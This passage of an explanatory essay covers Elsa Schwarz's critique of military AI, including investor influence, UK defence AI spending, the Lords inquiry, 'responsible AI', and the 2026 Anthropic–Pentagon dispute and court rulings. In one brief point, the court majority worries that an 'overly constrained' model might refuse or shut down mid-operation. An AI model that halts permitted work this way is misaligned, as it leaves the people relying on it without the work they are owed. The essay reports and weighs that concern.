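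The newcomers have not displaced the old contractors. According to Toh and Ayoub, Lockheed Martin earned $76 billion from defence contracts in the 2025 fiscal year, while Palantir and Anduril earned about $0.9 billion each. Lockheed also spent more on lobbying, $11.7 million to Palantir's $4.4 million, but Palantir spent about 30 times as much per dollar of defence revenue. This fits Schwarz's view that the newcomers invest heavily in changing the market because they do not yet dominate it.

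### Saving democracy, or the world

Schwarz told the Carnegie Council that many of these companies market their weapons as a defence of democracy, often with Franklin Roosevelt's wartime phrase "the arsenal of democracy". She objects that democracy survives through political work, which weapons cannot do, and that wars tend to suspend democratic oversight. She is right about oversight, but her first point goes too far, because political work alone would not have stopped the Russian army outside Kyiv in 2022. Her argument is stronger as a warning to buyers that a company's talk of democracy is no evidence that its drone works or that they need it.

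She also noticed that some companies publish careful documents about ethics and the law of war while their chief executives say shocking things on talk shows. She thinks this is deliberate. The remarks attract attention, and when critics complain, the company can point to the documents.

Investors and start-ups also tell stories about crisis. Schwarz cites opinion pieces that warn of a war on three fronts with China, Russia and Iran. Such warnings make the companies that promise to prevent or win that war seem more valuable. In *Conjuring the End*, Schwarz (2025) applies the same reasoning to claims that AI will save or destroy humanity. She calls such stories "techno-eschatology", after the branch of theology about death, judgement, heaven and hell.

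Schwarz describes two groups who tell stories about AI's future. Effective accelerationists, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, promise abundance and want companies to develop AI without restraint. Effective altruists with links to Silicon Valley fear that AI could wipe out humanity, but also expect enormous benefits if people can make it safe. In Schwarz's view, both groups treat AI as something close to a god, and both have invested in AI companies. Investors will pay more for a share in a company that they think could build such an AI. Politicians who believe the story seek advice from people who claim to understand the technology, which gives those people power as well as money.

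The hosts of Age of AI asked Schwarz which political possibilities these stories shut down. She answers in the essay that if powerful AI seems inevitable, people stop discussing kinds of progress that do not depend on it.

Schwarz explains well who gains from these stories, but a prediction can be true even if people profit from it. Many people who fear AI also own no part of an AI company. People who take the risk of extinction seriously may ask governments for limits that would cost investors a great deal, and accelerationists would oppose those limits. By treating the two groups as "two sides of the same quasi-spiritual coin", Schwarz makes their disagreement look less important than it is.

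### Britain as a test case

Schwarz also traces these ideas in British policy, and wrote a policy brief, *Beware the Hype*, whose intended readers included the Ministry of Defence. On 13 January 2025 the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, drafted by the venture capital entrepreneur Matt Clifford, and accepted all 50 of its recommendations. In *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, published by Just Security, Schwarz criticised the plan for putting innovation above regulation. For example, the plan would require regulators to report every year on how they had helped AI to grow. She compared its proposed "Sovereign AI" unit, which would invest public money in AI companies, to a Pentagon unit that acts as a state venture fund. She also noted that Clifford had investments in Helsing, a European military AI start-up.

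Schwarz only presumed that venture capital thinking would apply to defence, and she did not claim that it ran through the whole plan. She also cited warnings that AI might soon plateau as a source of progress and wealth, but this had not happened by the end of 2026.

Schwarz next criticised the Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, which aimed to make the armed forces "ten times more lethal" and proposed £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors with weapons. In *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity of the military*, she applied her earlier argument about haste to this system. She imagined commanders responding to an AI warning about a hostile tank near a border, then finding that it was a school bus. In her 2026 essay she traced the language of tenfold improvement to a business book by the investors Peter Thiel and Blake Masters, and called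 its use for lethality "both meaningless and disturbing".

The government still gave the targeting web nearly £2 billion in the Defence Investment Plan, double what the review had recommended, according to Airforce Technology. It also promised over £5 billion for autonomous systems by 2030. The law firm CMS's *UK Defence Investment Plan* also lists a new £200 million fund for investment in AI. Keir Starmer's government, which published the plan, ended later in 2026.

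These sums are small compared with spending on older programmes. Over the same four years, the ministry plans to spend £63.6 billion on nuclear forces and £27.8 billion on air forces. It also justifies the new systems by what it has seen in Ukraine, and it could have decided it needed them without pressure from investors.

But on 1 December 2026 the ministry published a strategy to attract more private finance. Military Technologies' *UK publishes defence finance strategy as private pledges reach £16 billion* (2026) reports that the government wants this money to add to public spending, not replace it. Some of it will come from private equity firms, which usually buy established businesses and so depend less than venture funds on one spectacular success. Business Quarter's *£500m partnership targets British defence investment* (2026) describes a partnership with one such firm, Bridgepoint.

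Schwarz's presumption about the Sovereign AI unit was right. In November 2026 the government's Sovereign AI Fund and its National Security Strategic Investment Fund both bought stakes in Agon, a company that builds tools for training and testing autonomous defence systems. According to Business Quarter's *UK funds join Agon's $70m defence round* (2026), the deal valued Agon at about $450 million. If Agon sells to the British armed forces, the government will be both a customer and a part-owner, and will have a financial interest in the success of systems it is supposed to judge on their merits.

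## Who should set the limits on military AI, and is obeying the law enough?

The British government also sets the rules for the autonomous systems it buys and invests in. Schwarz had a chance to influence those rules in 2023, when a House of Lords committee was studying AI in weapon systems.

### The House of Lords inquiry

In *Written Evidence (AIW0009)*, Schwarz urged the committee in April 2023 to define "autonomous weapon" precisely. She recommended the Red Cross's definition, because precision makes it easier to regulate the right things.

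She had more doubts about the Ministry of Defence's five ethical principles for AI. After attending a Royal Air Force workshop on them in 2022, she concluded that they were "core challenges", which the forces would often be unable to meet. One principle, for example, requires people to understand the AI they use, but frequent updates may make that impossible outside very narrow settings. She wrote that autonomous weapons that target people, or operate in fast-changing battles, could not "be responsibly employed" at that stage. She wanted the ministry to treat its principles as a guide for restricting the roll-out of military AI.

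Schwarz also saw a diplomatic reason to go slowly. She quoted Carlos Sorreta, a Philippine foreign-affairs official, who told a summit that delays in armed conflict are "critical breathing spaces for diplomacy to work".

The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. It agreed with Schwarz on several points, though it took evidence from many people, so how far she persuaded it is unknown. It wanted the government to adopt definitions of fully and partially autonomous weapons, and to build meaningful human control into every such weapon that uses AI. It called for a swift international agreement prohibiting weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict. It also asked for clear thresholds at which a weapon that keeps learning after deployment would need a new legal review.

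In the UK Government's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), ministers accepted much of this, including the need for human control and better training. They promised to publish the minutes of the ministry's AI ethics panel. But they refused to adopt a definition, because campaigners might use it as the starting point for a ban. They called that prospect "a threat to UK Defence interests", and said existing law already prohibited the outcomes that worried the committee.

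Their fear had some basis, because a definition that depends on what a weapon could do might cover one whose owner has permanently switched off its autonomous mode. But in the same reply the government said it opposed autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Parliament can hardly check that promise if the government won't say which weapons it applies to.

Ministers were thinking as the likely owners of such weapons. Schwarz told Computer Weekly in 2023 that the countries more likely to be targets "need to have a large stake and a say". She pointed out that the great powers dominating the debate have not been on the receiving end of expeditionary wars in the past half-century. About 30 countries had called for a pre-emptive ban by late 2022. Giving likely targets a say is fair, but they do not always favour restraint. Ukraine, under attack for years, has opened its front line to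 companies that want to test new weapons.

### Doubts about "responsible AI"

British ministers call their approach "responsible AI", a label governments and companies use for AI that they say meets legal, safety or ethical standards. Schwarz (2024) argues in *The (im)possibility of responsible military AI governance*, a post on the Red Cross's law blog, that the technology itself makes such standards hard to meet.

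Frequent updates make military software hard to test and review. Schwarz cites a suggestion that drones need updates every six to 12 weeks to remain effective. If testing a version took three months, the forces would have replaced it before the testers finished. The British government's answer is to repeat a legal review only after a material change. That would save time, but someone would have to judge whether an update was material before anyone had fully tested it. Schwarz concludes that governments see where the limits should lie only once a system is in use, when they are managing its risks instead of deciding whether to accept them. Investors who want quick sales also make lengthy testing less likely.

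She also thinks that AI tends to spread. She quotes Günther Anders, who wrote in 1988 that "every machine is expansionistic". AI works better with more data and more connected systems, so once officers have it everywhere, they stop asking whether to use it and look for more ways to do so. Schwarz expects armies to move from recognising targets to "discovering" them, as software searches whole regions for people whose behaviour looks suspicious. She compares this with the "disposition matrix", an American system for tracking terrorism suspects in the early 2010s. That example partly counts against her, because American officials already wanted long target lists for policy reasons before today's AI existed, and software has made that demand easier to meet.

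Schwarz welcomes international meetings on military AI, but she writes that responsible military AI will "remain a chimera" unless governments are willing not to use AI when its risks exceed its benefits. Outsiders can therefore test any ministry that calls its military AI responsible by asking which systems it has turned down.

### Lawful but wrong

After pagers and walkie-talkies exploded across Lebanon in September 2024, a reporter asked the Pentagon's press secretary, Major General Pat Ryder, whether the attack was ethical. "I'm not a lawyer," Ryder replied. In *Beyond Law*, published in Just Security, Schwarz and Renic cite this answer as a sign that officials now treat moral questions as legal ones. Schwarz and Renic regard the law as a minimum, so an army still has to ask whether it should do what the law allows.

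Suppose an army attacks ten targets a week and expects each strike to kill two bystanders, which its lawyers accept as proportionate. It then buys AI software that finds 100 such targets a week, and attacks them all. Expected bystander deaths rise from 20 a week to 200. Each strike is as lawful as before, and the lawyers never have to ask whether the campaign justifies ten times as many civilian deaths.

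Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the law better than people do, because people can go beyond what the law requires. A soldier who may lawfully shoot an enemy asleep in camp can decide not to, whereas a machine that follows its rules perfectly will fire. The same freedom lets soldiers behave worse than the law allows, as Heller would point out, so the argument depends partly on how often they use it to show mercy.

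*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) similarly separates ethics from compliance, and warns against confusing traceability with accountability. A log can show who approved a target, but not whether that person gave it any thought.

In her Nuffield essay, Schwarz blames moral philosophers for some of this confusion. The trolley problem asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Schwarz thinks this puzzle and its many variants teach people to treat ethics as a calculation in which human beings are variables. She sees similar reasoning when armies estimate collateral damage. She regards ethics as a practice between people, and thinks those who decide to kill must "wrestle with the weight of responsibility".

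Schwarz offers no evidence that philosophers' puzzles changed how armies behave, and armies had their own reasons to count deaths. Counting also protects civilians, since nobody can call a strike disproportionate without estimating how many people it will kill. She objects to basing ethics on numbers alone, a position that is easier to defend than rejecting numbers altogether.

*Beyond Law* uses the ban on landmines as a more practical example of what ethics can do. Landmines were no more harmful in the 1990s than in earlier decades, but attitudes to the protection of individuals had changed. Campaigners took advantage of that change, and in 1997 states signed the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia.

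Their decision raises the question of whether ethics is a luxury in war, which Schwarz's audiences keep asking her. She told the Lords that a war fought without regard for its human side cannot prepare the way for peace. That is a good answer for a country much stronger than its enemy, which can safely hold back and will have to live with the survivors. It is less convincing for a country that may lose, because a defeated country has little influence over the peace.

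### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Schwarz calls responsible AI an "elastic moniker" in her September 2026 essay for Ethics & International Affairs. Earlier that year, both sides in an American dispute had applied the label to opposite policies. She traces the word "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return, and takes it to mean that people must answer to the people their actions affect.

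The AI company Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025. The contract barred the department from using Anthropic's language model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to include the words "any lawful use" in future AI contracts. Relations worsened after media reports that US forces had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

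According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the new wording. The government threatened to take control of the technology under the 1950 Defense Production Act or to declare Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain. Together, these threats implied that the armed forces needed Claude but could not safely keep it. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

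In *When AI meets the military*, written for *The Conversation* before the deadline, Schwarz and Renic said that Anthropic "deserves credit" for apparently resisting. But they noted that its limits protected only American citizens from mass surveillance. The limits also did not cover the many ways AI can speed up or expand violence while a person remains formally in charge. US forces already had Claude in Maven, and an officer who hurried through Maven's recommendations would break neither limit.

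Schwarz and Renic also noted that Anthropic loosened its general safety policy on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, dropping a promise not to release models unless it could guarantee in advance that it had reduced their risks. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company can drop the limits it sets itself on military AI in the same way.

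Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, an article for *Opinio Juris*, reached a similar verdict that week. They judged Anthropic's limits stricter than its competitors' but still "quite minimal". They also asked who interprets the law when a company and an army disagree about what is lawful. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the army does. The article ends with five recommendations:

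1. Contracts should state clearly which military uses of AI they permit and forbid, and how anyone will oversee them.
2. States should carry out thorough legal reviews of new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and adapt those reviews to AI.
3. AI companies should have transparent internal rules that match humanitarian and human rights law, and so should their investors.
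4. States should keep working at the UN to clarify standards for human judgement, control and accountability.
5. AI decision-support systems need closer scrutiny and limits of their own.

The dispute shows that a contract alone can do little. Anthropic's contract already named the forbidden uses, and its customer demanded that it drop those bans. The call for scrutiny of decision-support systems goes further, because it would cover the kind of work Claude does in Maven.

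Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove its products within 180 days. President Trump had already announced that the department would stop working with what he called a "radical left, woke" company, according to Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026).

The courts have since disagreed with each other. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She struck down a designation under one law and blocked Trump's government-wide ban. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under another law by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Anthropic says the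 designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

Anthropic then asked the Washington court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). As of 20 November 2026, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would.

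### Should a company decide?

Many people who dislike "any lawful use" may still not want a software company to decide how their country fights. In *In Claude We Trust?*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative advocacy group, Thayer (2026) argues that "no company should be able to dictate the terms of war". He would leave that to the federal government, including Congress. The majority in the Washington court worried that an "overly constrained" model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

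The court's worry is reasonable for a model that might refuse an instruction during a battle, though an army can test a model for refusals before relying on it. The worry is less reasonable for terms that both sides signed in advance. A company that refuses to sell something for a particular use is not dictating the terms of war as long as the army can buy from someone else. Google, OpenAI and xAI all had contracts with the department, but in early 2026 Claude was the only model in some classified systems, which gave Anthropic more power than an ordinary supplier has.

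Schwarz should have some sympathy with Thayer. She has long complained that private companies have too much influence over war, and she told Computer Weekly that "what affects everyone should be decided by everyone". It would be better for Congress to set these limits by law than for a company to set them in its terms of use. But until Congress acts, allowing "any lawful use" leaves officials to interpret the existing rules for themselves. Elections do not fully solve this problem, because the foreigners an army watches or bombs cannot vote in them.

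Another objection to Schwarz is that ethics restrains nobody unless someone can enforce it. *Beyond Law* itself quotes the legal scholar Charles Garraway's remark that morality without law is only an aspiration. Schwarz and Renic admit that ethics supplies "no checklist of easy answers", which leaves a commander unsure what to do differently. They could answer that the law of armed conflict often goes unenforced too, and that moral pressure is one reason governments enforce it at all. Even so, the landmine campaigners succeeded by getting a legal rule adopted.

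Some of Schwarz's concerns would be fairly easy to turn into rules. If an army required ten minutes of human review for every target that software proposed, one officer could approve at most six an hour, instead of the 80 reported for Maven. The rule would give the officer time to think, though it could not ensure that the officer used it that way. An inspector could check the records to see whether officers had complied.

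### The UN talks and the question of a ban

No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force in late 2026. States have discussed one for about a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus, so a single government can block them. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement by 2025, without saying whether it would be binding. The group had a draft by December 2025, but Dorsey and colleagues reported before its March 2026 session that states still disagreed about definitions, scope and the need for binding rules. In August, according to Moffett, the United Nations and the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target people autonomously.

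The draft describes only weapons that act without an operator's intervention, so a treaty with that scope would not cover Gospel, Lavender or Maven.

Schwarz's statements support binding limits more clearly than a total ban. She asked the Lords for regulation and a restricted roll-out. Her remarks to Computer Weekly about a ban or heavy regulation described what the countries likely to be attacked want, though she plainly sympathised. She also claims that weapons which target people cannot yet be used responsibly. That would justify prohibiting those weapons, at least for now, and the UN and the Red Cross draw the line in the same place. That prohibition would still allow a ship to defend itself automatically against missiles.

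Schwarz wants restraint well beyond that line. In the Nuffield essay she calls for "maximally restrictive ideas about the use of violence". These would apply to an officer with a list of recommended targets as much as to a weapon that fires by itself.
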